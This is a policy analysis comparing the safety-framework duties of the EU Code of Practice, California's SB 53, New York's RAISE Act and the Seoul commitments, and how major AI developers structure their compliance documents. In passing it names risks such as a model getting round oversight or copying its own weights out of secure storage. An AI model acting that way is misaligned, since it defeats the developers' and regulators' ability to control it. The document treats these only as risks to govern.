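The state laws and the Code treat accidental releases differently. If a vaccine researcher follows a model's mistaken advice about containment and a virus escapes, the states' CBRN clause doesn't apply, because nobody has created or released a weapon. The Code, however, expressly includes CBRN accidents.

A framework meant to satisfy all four laws would therefore do best to follow the Code on cyberattacks, pathogens and manipulation, and add the states' list of autonomous crimes.

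### How OpenAI joins the definitions

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes roughly this approach. It is both OpenAI's compliance framework for California and the public summary of its framework under the Code. OpenAI uses "systemic" for both catastrophic risks under SB 53 and systemic risks under the AI Act. Its combined definition includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident.

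OpenAI lists the same four categories as the Code. Its cyber and CBRN descriptions closely follow the Code's wording, so they cover human-directed attacks as well as CBRN accidents. The state laws also cover crimes an AI commits autonomously, and OpenAI places these under loss of control, which includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The document cites only California and EU laws as examples of those it is designed to meet, but the same definition should also work for New York and Illinois.

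For California, the one visible flaw in OpenAI's wording is that it mentions more than 50 deaths but not serious injuries, which SB 53 also counts. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's figure. The omission probably has no legal effect, because the figures are only examples and OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that "systemic" covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them.

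The figures could also narrow the EU concept in practice. They come from state law and have no equivalent in the AI Act, but they are the only numbers in the definition. An employee deciding whether a harm is severe might therefore exclude the $400 million cyberattack, which the Code would cover. Legally, the word "including" rules out this reading. So does listing harmful manipulation among the categories, since manipulating public opinion need not kill anyone or destroy property.

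OpenAI's description of manipulation is a little narrower than the Code's. It focuses on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The Code also covers the distortion of beliefs and the targeting of high-stakes decision-makers, for example when a model gradually deceives a finance minister over many conversations. OpenAI's phrase "the strategic distortion of human behavior" could cover that case but doesn't mention it.

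A more serious doubt concerns the risks beyond the four categories. OpenAI says that its definition "currently addresses" these four and describes a broad assessment that draws on outside experts and government agencies. It doesn't describe the Code's step of compiling candidates from the five types of risk, or explain why privacy, discrimination and public mental health are absent. OpenAI may have considered these harms and decided that they weren't specific to the most advanced capabilities, which the Code would allow. The public summary doesn't show whether it did, but the AI Office can check the full framework.

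The joined definition covers, at least in outline, what the state laws require and all four of the Code's specified risks, but it barely reflects the EU's wider search for risks. A clearer draft would apply the figures only to the state definition, add serious injuries, state that the EU definition has no numerical minimum, and commit the company to searching for further risks.

Joining the definitions may increase OpenAI's legal exposure in California too. OpenAI calls the whole document its framework under SB 53, so if it broke a promise about manipulation, the Attorney General could argue it had failed to comply with its framework, even though manipulation isn't a catastrophic risk in itself. OpenAI could reply that SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so promises about other harms aren't legally part of it.

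### Why a voluntary policy may use another definition

OpenAI still maintains its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, and warns that the policy may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI says this is because the policy is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's own evolving practices.

The states used figures, listed routes and exclusions in their legal definitions so that a court can decide whether a duty applies. A voluntary policy helps a company decide where to concentrate its testing and when to add safeguards. The company might reserve its most expensive safeguards for harms that could kill thousands of people. Or it might act earlier than the law requires, for instance when a model becomes able to speed up AI research, before anyone can identify a likely victim or estimate a loss.

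If a voluntary policy sets a higher threshold for harm than the law does, the compliance framework must also cover the harms between the two thresholds. For example, an attack that might kill 200 people would not count as severe under a voluntary policy with a threshold of 1,000 deaths, but it could still be a catastrophic risk under the laws of all three states.

Defining one term in two ways can also make public statements risky. A company that checked only the definition in its voluntary policy might announce that its new model poses no catastrophic risk. If the model did pose such a risk under the lower statutory figures, the announcement could breach the state laws' ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company could plead good faith, but naming the definition it had used would be safer.

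## What must the document say under each regime?

California and New York require large frontier developers to cover the same ten subjects in a framework. The Code covers nearly all of them, adds several more and sets rules for the quality of the work behind the document. The Seoul commitments are shorter and focus on thresholds.

The table compares the European Commission's text of the Code with *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Code's column includes what a signatory must do as well as what it must write down. Illinois has no column because, according to METR's comparison, SB 315 is close to California's law apart from a few additions such as an annual audit.

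| Subject | The Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Measurable tiers for the four specified risks; reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable; forecasts of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | How the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Same subject, in detail | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with examples and an explanation of how the company chose them |
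| Evaluation | Quick tests at set points in development; full, state-of-the-art evaluation before release | How it assesses models against its thresholds | Same subject, in detail | Risk assessment before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| Mitigations | Safeguards for each tier, robust against attempts to get round them | How it applies mitigations in response to its assessments | Same subject, in detail | How it will keep risks within the thresholds |
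| Deployment decisions | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable; explain whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision | How it reviews assessments and mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use | Same subject, in detail | Proceed only if the remaining risk stays below the thresholds |
| Outside evaluators | Qualified, independent evaluators must test the model, with two exceptions | How it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Same subject, in detail | How, if at all, outsiders help to assess the risks and the framework |
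| Weight security | A goal that names the expected attackers, and listed measures or equivalents | How it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer | Same subject, in detail | Robust controls for unreleased weights |
| Internal use | The rule on acceptable risk also covers the signatory's own use | How it manages risks from internal use, including a model getting round oversight | Same subject, in detail | No separate item |
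| Governance | Who oversees, manages, monitors and checks the work on risk | Internal practices that ensure it carries out its processes | Same subject, in detail | Roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources |
| Incident response | Processes for tracking, investigating and reporting serious incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Same subject, in detail | No separate item |
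| Use of standards | The framework must be state of the art; signatories may be able to rely on international standards | How it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice | Same subject, in detail | Take account of international standards and emerging best practice |
| Review | Assessment every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework | Yearly review; publication of material changes within 30 days | Same timetable as SB 53 | Public explanation of changes; no timetable |

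### Describing an approach and meeting a standard

Under SB 53, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. Suppose one company sets its biological threshold at a model that gives a trained scientist some expert help, while another sets it at a model that can guide a novice through the whole process. Both have described how they define a threshold, so both probably meet that part of the law. SB 53 then holds each company to the commitments it chose to make.

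An attorney general could argue that a sentence such as "we do not use third parties" isn't one of the "documented technical and organizational protocols" that make up a framework under SB 53. The company would reply that its approach is not to use third parties, and that the law only requires it to describe that approach honestly.

The Code also requires a description, but it sets a standard for what the signatory describes. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code's glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. Signatories must update the framework to keep it state-of-the-art, because an unchanged framework can fall below the standard as methods elsewhere improve. The Code's preamble allows a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out a systemic risk.

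Even so, signatories set much of the standard themselves, because each one writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify those criteria and add a safety margin in case its tests missed part of a model's ability or users find a way round its safeguards. It may develop, sell or use the model only if the risk meets the criteria. If the risk is too high, or is likely to be soon, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. The Seoul commitments contain a similar rule. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the developer only to describe how it reviews its assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy.

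The regimes differ in the same way on governance. A company whose head of research also supervises risk monitoring could satisfy SB 53 by describing that arrangement accurately. Under the Code, a signatory's governance is presumed adequate if a board committee oversees risk and the executive who monitors it has no responsibility for research or products. This company would not qualify for that presumption, so it would have to show that its arrangement was suitable.

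### Security for model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model outside its developer's control. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. A short paragraph might be enough, explaining that only certain staff can access the weights, that the company encrypts stored copies and that it logs every transfer. The company does not have to name the attackers it has in mind or show that these measures would stop them.

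A signatory of the Code must first define a "Security Goal" that names the threats its measures should withstand, including at least insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes the external threat as a group with roughly the skill of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has substantial infrastructure for attacks but no access to the company. Insider threats include employees, infiltrators, accidental leaks and the model itself, if it tries to copy its weights out of secure storage.

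The minimum covers government hackers only if they count as "other expected threat actors". When a signatory decides which attackers to expect, it must consider what its current and future models can do. A company whose model can find serious software flaws unaided would struggle to argue that no foreign intelligence service would want it.

An appendix to the Code lists measures for meeting the goal, including:

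- a registry of every device and location that stores the weights
- encryption with at least 256-bit security
- checks at least every six months on who and what can reach the weights
- background checks on staff who might get access
- sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, that make it harder for a model to copy itself out

A signatory may replace any of these with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the replacement to the AI Office in its Model Report. The California paragraph about staff access, encryption and logs would therefore fall well short of showing compliance with the Code. It might come closer to being sufficient in a framework, where the Code requires only a high-level description. The Code puts the full account of the Security Goal in the Model Report and doesn't expressly require the framework to state the goal. But a framework has to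 describe the security needed at each risk tier, and a reader couldn't judge that description without knowing which attackers the company had in mind.

On security, SB 53 is broader than the Code in one respect. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. SB 53 still requires the framework to describe how the developer protects such a model's unreleased weights if the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

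### Outside evaluation

SB 53 also requires the developer to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations. A developer could write that it consults outside experts "where appropriate". If it then released a model that no outsider had tested, it would be hard to show that it had broken its framework. The transparency report must still summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, so the public would find out.

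The Code requires independent evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the signatory's own tests. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents this as an answer to long-standing concerns about companies "grading their own homework". The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. SB 53 doesn't define a third party, so a consultancy that earned most of its income from one developer could qualify as one under SB 53 but would probably not count as independent under the Code.

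The Code also requires that evaluators have adequate access, computing power and time, and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Where appropriate, they should be able to test a version of the model without its usual safeguards, since a refusal can hide what the model can do. METR notes that a signatory's most capable models undergo outside evaluation at least every six months.

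Signatories need no outside evaluator in two situations. The first is when the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, with similar or lower scores on relevant benchmarks and no new routes to harm. The second is when they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception might matter more for manipulation than its place in an appendix suggests, because testing methods are still new and qualified evaluators could be scarce.

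After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. A California framework could omit all of these requirements.

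### What "in detail" adds in New York

The RAISE Act lists the same ten subjects as SB 53, in the same order and in almost the same words, but introduces them differently. A framework for California "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the subjects, while one for New York "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them. METR is right that New York requires a more detailed framework, but this wording is the only basis for that requirement. The Act doesn't define "in detail" or prescribe any test or safeguard.

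The change from "approaches" to "handles" may matter a little. A company can approach a subject by having a general policy on it, whereas "handles" refers more to what its staff actually do. Suppose a California framework contains the sentence "We use outside experts to test for biological risks before major releases." For New York, a careful lawyer would probably specify which releases count as major, what access the experts get, and how their findings reach the person who decides on the release.

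Each detail a developer adds is another commitment it could later fail to meet. If the developer uses the same document in California, it must keep the extra commitments there too.

New York's new office could reduce the uncertainty by explaining how much detail is enough. The RAISE Act authorises it to adopt regulations and to consider further reporting or publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency. California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over the contents of frameworks. That office's power to make regulations concerns the federal rules that can stand in for incident reporting.

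### Reviews and updates

SB 53 and the RAISE Act set the same timetable. A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate, so a review may end without any change. If the developer does change the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but only if the change is material. Neither law defines "material", though raising the threshold at which a model needs stronger safeguards surely counts and correcting a job title presumably doesn't.

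The framework must also describe any criteria that trigger an update and how the developer decides that it has changed a model enough to need a new transparency report. The developer therefore sets part of its own timetable for updates and reports, and must then keep to it.

The 30-day rule leaves unclear whether a developer can act on a change to its framework before publishing it. Suppose a developer drops a promise of outside testing on 1 March, releases an untested model on 10 March and publishes the revised framework, with its reasons, on 28 March. It has met the deadline, but its published framework still contained the promise on the day of release. An attorney general could argue that the published version binds the developer until it publishes a replacement. The developer could reply that the law lets it make the change first and publish later. A developer can avoid this dispute by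 publishing the new version before relying on it.

The Code has an earlier deadline for the first version. A signatory must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. After that, it must assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own adherence to it, no longer holds up. The Code gives these examples of such grounds:

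- The signatory will change how it develops models in a way that could make their risks unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are already unacceptable.
- The risks have changed materially, for instance because safeguards have become less effective or a model has gained new capabilities.

The incident may involve a similar model from another company, so a signatory has to monitor incidents at its competitors. California and New York have no equivalent trigger unless the developer writes one into its framework.

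The Code's assessment is also broader than the states' yearly review. The signatory must judge whether the framework suits its current models and those it expects to have over the next 12 months. It must record each time it failed to follow the framework, explain why, and plan how to prevent further lapses. Every update, however small, needs a changelog, version number and date.

If a company uses one framework for both regimes, this record of lapses could cause it legal trouble in the United States. A note that staff skipped a promised test is good practice under the Code, but it's also an admission that the company departed from its framework, which SB 53 treats as a violation. The Code doesn't require the company to publish the assessment, though an attorney general who sued might well try to obtain it.

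The Code separately requires signatories to repeat a model's full assessment if something seriously undermines their reasons for considering its risk acceptable, such as further training, new tools, a new kind of use or a better test that casts doubt on earlier results. If they change the model deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. They must also update the Model Report for each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe.

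### METR's example of a merged framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, shows how the Code and SB 53 might fit into one document. The August 2025 version followed the Code. In November, after California had enacted SB 53, METR revised the text and marked the source of its passages. One mark is for the specific items the Code lists, another for the Code's general duty to describe risk assessment and mitigation, a third for SB 53, and a fourth for text that METR doesn't derive directly from the Code or SB 53, such as example methods and best practices.

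METR made fairly modest additions for SB 53. The November version has a new section on risk reports about internal use. When the imaginary developer decides which risks to assess, it now also considers whether a model's conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Elsewhere, METR only needed to add footnotes. For example, the August version already had risk tiers for the Code, so METR added a footnote saying that SB 53 also requires thresholds.

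A framework based on the Code can therefore cover California's list with little new text. Starting from SB 53 would be harder, because the developer would have to add forecasts, criteria for acceptable risk and a justification for each.

The example also shows how much a developer must decide for itself. METR's first cyber tier begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The second begins at 40 hours and calls for security against sophisticated state attackers. METR stresses that the Code prescribes neither the tiers nor the safeguards attached to them. METR also notes that a company whose model has already reached the example's biological tier must write a higher one, because the Code requires a tier that has not yet been reached.

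The example's CBRN tier does not cover everything the two regimes require. It concerns weapons that could kill more than 100 people, but the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model that could help someone kill 70 people might never reach the tier, although it could pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53. METR also leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of the tier because it expects radiological weapons to cause few deaths and regards nuclear material as too hard to obtain. Those may be good reasons, but both regimes name these weapons, so a developer that copied the tier would still need to explain elsewhere how it had assessed them.

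In the Code's glossary, mitigations include governance measures such as incident reporting. METR reads the general duty to describe "mitigation" more narrowly, as covering only safety and security measures, so it concludes that the framework needn't describe internal governance and incident reporting under that duty. That reading is also open to question, and a cautious signatory would describe these processes, as METR's example does anyway.

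METR labels its example framework a draft, leaves placeholders in it and warns that it "may not be fully adherent and compliant". METR also doesn't believe that the example is state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A signatory that adopted it unchanged would therefore fall short of the Code's first commitment, which requires a state-of-the-art framework. The November version predates the RAISE Act's final wording and SB 315, so it has no marks for New York or Illinois.

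### A framework written for one regime

A developer that wrote only for SB 53 could leave out most of what the Code requires it to justify. Its framework might have no risk tier that its models have yet to reach, no forecast of when its models will become more dangerous and no explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable. It could also omit harmful manipulation. The framework would cover the right subjects for New York but might be too brief.

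A framework written only for the Code would have smaller gaps. It might not explain how the company incorporates national standards, or when a modified model needs a new transparency report. It would probably discuss internal use in the general assessment, but without the specific account SB 53 requires of how the company manages a model that gets around oversight. It could also omit the criminal conduct on the states' list.

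A framework written to meet only the Seoul commitments would have clear thresholds and a promise to stop, but it might not cover incidents or internal use, or set a date for the next review. The commitments also include some points that the state laws lack. Under the commitments, companies should seek input on their thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, give specific examples of intolerable risk, and monitor how close a model is to a threshold.

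All these regimes let the developer choose the capability level or probability of harm at which it must stop. The Code accepts a verbal estimate of risk, such as "moderate", so even its signatories need not put a number on the chance of a disaster. No regime requires a government to approve the framework before the developer releases a model, or sets a minimum budget or number of staff for safety work.

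None of the regimes requires a developer to plan for what it will do if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. METR's August version touched on competition in one of its suggested safeguards. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, the developer would monitor the acceleration and, if necessary, try to coordinate a less extreme pace. Adding such a promise to a framework would be voluntary.

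## How have developers arranged their documents?

In late 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each had one main safety framework. In November, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared those five documents with the requirements of the Code. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a second document for regulators and kept the first as a voluntary safety policy. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft had instead revised their existing documents.

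None of the six developers appears to publish a separate framework for each jurisdiction. OpenAI comes closest, because its public document is partly a summary of a fuller framework for the EU.

### Anthropic's compliance framework and voluntary policy

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. The company was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

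In its announcement, Anthropic called the document its compliance framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", without listing the others. In a later statement, reposted by MarketNews, Anthropic mentioned SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's codes of practice, and said it addresses such requirements through public documents "including" the compliance framework. That wording leaves unclear whether the framework addresses the EU requirements by itself or together with other documents.

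Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and covers different harms from its compliance framework. According to the July edition of Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), the policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields such as AI development. The compliance framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A model that could run a destructive cyberattack would therefore come under the compliance framework but might not reach any threshold in the voluntary policy. The voluntary policy would cover a model that could automate AI research, but the compliance framework would cover it only if Anthropic treated that ability as part of another risk.

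Harmful manipulation was not on the list of harms in Anthropic's December announcement but had appeared by July. Anthropic seems to have extended the framework in between, which would bring it into line with the four risks specified in the Code.

The two documents also change at different speeds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.0 on 24 February, which added sections on industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months to explain whether it should continue developing and deploying its models given the risks. It made minor edits on 2 April, and its change history (Anthropic, 2026) dates version 3.2 to 29 April. That version lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint most of Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve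 the reviewers. Anthropic doesn't treat this policy as its SB 53 framework, so in its view none of these edits triggered the law's requirement to publish a justification.

### OpenAI's framework and its two responsible companies

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53's framework duty took effect. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) doesn't say which document met the duty until then, though the Preparedness Framework is the obvious candidate. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and describes the new document as applying the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal obligations.

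OpenAI's new California framework isn't fully self-contained. After a short section on governance, it refers the reader to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on how OpenAI governs deployment. A lawyer could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the California framework, and that OpenAI must therefore comply with the appendix too.

OpenAI divides legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 for covered models in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. Its board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

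The AI Office would presumably send questions to the Irish company, while California's Attorney General would sue OpCo. But both companies rely on the same tests and safeguards. If staff skipped a promised evaluation, OpCo could face a penalty in California and the Irish company would have weaker evidence that it complied with the AI Act.

OpenAI's legal team manages changes to the framework. Both the board of the Irish company and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee material updates. OpenAI doesn't say whether either body can block an update or what happens if they disagree.

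OpenAI expressly limits three provisions to the EU:

- The Irish board oversees systemic risk.
- If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, it will reassess the model and update the Model Report as appropriate.
- If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the Code, or needs new measures to keep following it, it will write and carry out a remediation plan.

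OpenAI also uses this document as its California framework, so California's Attorney General has less to enforce when a promise applies only in the EU.

Other promises that come from the Code have no such limit. OpenAI commits to keeping the whole framework state of the art, which the Code requires and SB 53 does not. It also promises to decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. This promise directly follows a sentence about models subject to the AI Act, and one of its exceptions cites an appendix of the Code, so OpenAI probably meant it only for the EU. But OpenAI also calls California's transparency report a "Model Report", so an attorney general could argue that the six-monthly check applies in California too.

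OpenAI has at least three documents: the voluntary policy, the Safety and Security Framework, and the public Frontier Governance Framework, which summarises the fuller Safety and Security Framework for EU purposes.

### Google's single document

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared on 17 April. Google doesn't present it as a filing under any law, either as a California framework or as a summary of an EU one. The closest it comes to doing so is a footnote about other work on safety frameworks, which links to Anthropic's page on SB 53.

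Even so, Google follows the Code closely in places. It uses the AI Act's term "high-impact capabilities" to define the framework's scope. As the Code requires, it promises to review the framework every year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the framework or its own adherence to it. Version 3.1 adds a security level designed to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, the two threats that every signatory's Security Goal must include.

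*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research group, draws a similar conclusion. The author finds that the new layout makes it easier to see how Google meets some of its regulatory obligations, and welcomes the apparent decision not to write a separate compliance framework. The post also notes that the framework now refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind".

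Google signed the Code and almost certainly counts as a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, so it needs a framework for both. This document is the most likely candidate. It doesn't mention SB 53, but that isn't in itself a violation, because the law's list of required subjects doesn't include a statement naming the law. The omission does mean that an attorney general who wanted to enforce a promise in the document would first have to show that Google published it to comply with SB 53. Google would have difficulty denying that unless it had published another framework.

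Google's document may not adequately cover two of the ten subjects listed in California's SB 53, governance and critical safety incidents. Its governance section is a single paragraph that assigns responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" without naming a role or committee. The document mentions detecting, responding to and reporting critical safety incidents only in passing, as part of Google's monitoring after release.

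### Microsoft's scope by reference to the laws

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has the same title as OpenAI's, but Microsoft traces its framework to the Seoul commitments and published the first version in February 2025, when those commitments fell due. That version covered CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. By February 2026, Microsoft had added loss of control and harmful manipulation, so the framework now covers all four of the Code's specified risks.

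Microsoft uses the laws to decide which models to test. Any model within the scope of "applicable laws", such as the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, first goes through benchmarks for general abilities like scientific reasoning and software engineering. Microsoft then assesses models that show frontier capabilities more deeply for the five dangerous capabilities. It repeats the general benchmarks at least every six months.

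Microsoft also tests models it has heavily fine-tuned, including other companies' models. It uses the European Commission's one-third rule to decide which ones qualify, but doesn't limit this testing to models it sells in the EU.

Because Microsoft defines the scope by reference to laws, it doesn't have to amend the framework whenever a legislature changes a threshold. The list of laws begins with "such as", so the framework should also cover Illinois's SB 315 without a new edition. But an engineer can't tell from the document alone whether a particular model is covered, because someone at Microsoft still has to apply each law's definitions.

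### xAI's move from California's law to the Code

xAI has kept one document but changed the regime that it follows. In August 2025, xAI (2025) had a Risk Management Framework that dealt with malicious use and loss of control. On 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework that reused much of the earlier text. xAI declared that the new document complied with SB 53 and quoted the law's definition of catastrophic risk in full.

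The December version set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its rate of dishonest answers also had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers under pressure to lie.

xAI (2026) rewrote the framework around the Code with effect from 30 June. It now covers the Code's four specified risks and follows the Code's sequence, from identifying risks and writing scenarios to deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The security section is more ambitious as well. In December, xAI aimed to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor". The June version has a Security Goal that also includes state-sponsored attackers.

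In other respects the new version is less specific. It omits both numerical conditions and the names of the tests that xAI uses for dangerous knowledge and hacking skill. It also no longer describes independent outside testing of xAI's models. One sentence mentions reviewing "the risk tiers" for each systemic risk, but the document lists no tiers. The same sentence appears word for word in OpenAI's framework, which lists tiers for every risk except manipulation. xAI's description of harmful manipulation matches Google DeepMind's wording, although a footnote attributes the terminology to the Code. xAI seems to have borrowed sentences from its competitors' documents without always including the parts those sentences refer to.

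The June version no longer mentions California. It has the same title as the December version, so it has presumably replaced that version as xAI's framework under SB 53. xAI may give the AI Office a fuller version with tiers, but SB 53 requires the published framework to address thresholds and third-party assessment. xAI also dropped the statutory definition, which contained the framework's only reference to murder, extortion or theft by a model acting alone.

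SB 53 requires a developer to publish its reasons for material changes. xAI's June document doesn't include them, though xAI may have published them elsewhere.

### Meta, Amazon and Mistral

Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework on 8 April 2026. Meta names no law in the announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It lists chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and, for the first time, loss of control. The framework applies to models that Meta releases openly and those it keeps behind an API or inside its own products.

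The announcement doesn't mention radiological or nuclear weapons, or harmful manipulation. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so it hasn't committed to assessing manipulation, but a framework meant to satisfy the state laws would have to address radiological and nuclear weapons.

Meta also introduced Safety & Preparedness Reports, starting with one for its Muse Spark model. Each report sets out the risk assessment, the test results, the reasons for releasing the model and the limitations Meta is still working on. These contents are close to what the state laws require in a transparency report, although Meta presents the reports as part of its own programme.

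Less is public about the legal role of Amazon's framework, and Mistral may not have published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, including Amazon but not Mistral. By that count, Mistral was ten months past the Seoul deadline. As signatories of the Code, both companies must still give the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk.

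| Document | Date | Laws named | Harms covered | Relation to a voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | SB 53, according to the announcement | Cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation by July 2026 | Separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act | CBRN, cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control, harmful manipulation | One document, which began as a Seoul commitment |
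| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | April 2026 | None in the announcement | Chemical and biological, cybersecurity, loss of control | Successor to the voluntary Frontier AI Framework |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | April 2026 | None | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | One document, which began as a voluntary policy |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | SB 53, AI Act and the Code | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Separate from the Preparedness Framework but refers to it |
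| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | June 2026 | AI Act, through the Code | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | One document; the December 2025 version named SB 53 |

### Preparations for New York

Microsoft is the only company in the table that clearly names the RAISE Act in its framework. It did so in February 2026, a month before New York finalised the law. Anthropic has mentioned the Act in public statements. OpenAI, Google and xAI published their frameworks after the governor signed the final amendment in March, but none of those frameworks mentions New York. All six documents are older than Illinois's SB 315.

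A developer may not need a new edition of its framework to comply with New York's RAISE Act, because the act lists the same ten subjects as SB 53. OpenAI describes its framework as meeting the requirements of "various frontier AI laws, including" those of California and the EU, so the description could also cover other laws. OpenAI would still need to decide which of its companies is responsible in New York, because it makes OpCo responsible only for complying with SB 53.

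The requirement to describe each subject "in detail" is more likely to force revisions. OpenAI's one-paragraph section on outside experts says the company "may solicit and obtain" their input. It lists what the experts might do, such as testing safeguards on a model that is approaching a new risk tier, but doesn't commit OpenAI to using them for any particular release. That probably describes an approach well enough for California, but New York's new office could reasonably ask when OpenAI calls on outside experts, how it chooses them and what access they get. xAI would have more to add, since its June framework doesn't describe any outside testing.

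### How Anthropic maps its practices to voluntary promises

The developers must also account for voluntary commitments, which no regulator enforces. Anthropic's Transparency Hub groups the company's practices by subject and lists the related commitments under each group. These include the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for advanced AI developers, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact commitments and the Trusted Tech Alliance. The table shows some of the groups.

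| Practice | Seoul commitments | G7 code of conduct | Other promises listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes | Yes | Seoul AI Business Pledge |
| Identifying risks | Yes | No | None |
| Internal and external risk assessment | Yes | Yes | Seoul AI Business Pledge, Trusted Tech Alliance |
| Sharing information on risks | Yes | Yes | Seoul AI Business Pledge |
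| Public reports on models | Yes | Yes | Seoul AI Business Pledge |
| Monitoring after release, and whistleblowing | No | Yes | Trusted Tech Alliance |
| Cybersecurity safeguards | No | Yes | Trusted Tech Alliance |
| Research on economic effects | No | Yes | New Delhi commitments, Seoul AI Business Pledge |
| Wider access to models | No | No | New Delhi commitments, Seoul AI Business Pledge, Trusted Tech Alliance |

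Narrower promises have their own sections. Anthropic links its election work to the Munich Accord, its work on terrorist content to the Christchurch Call, and its child safety work to principles from Thorn, a child protection charity.

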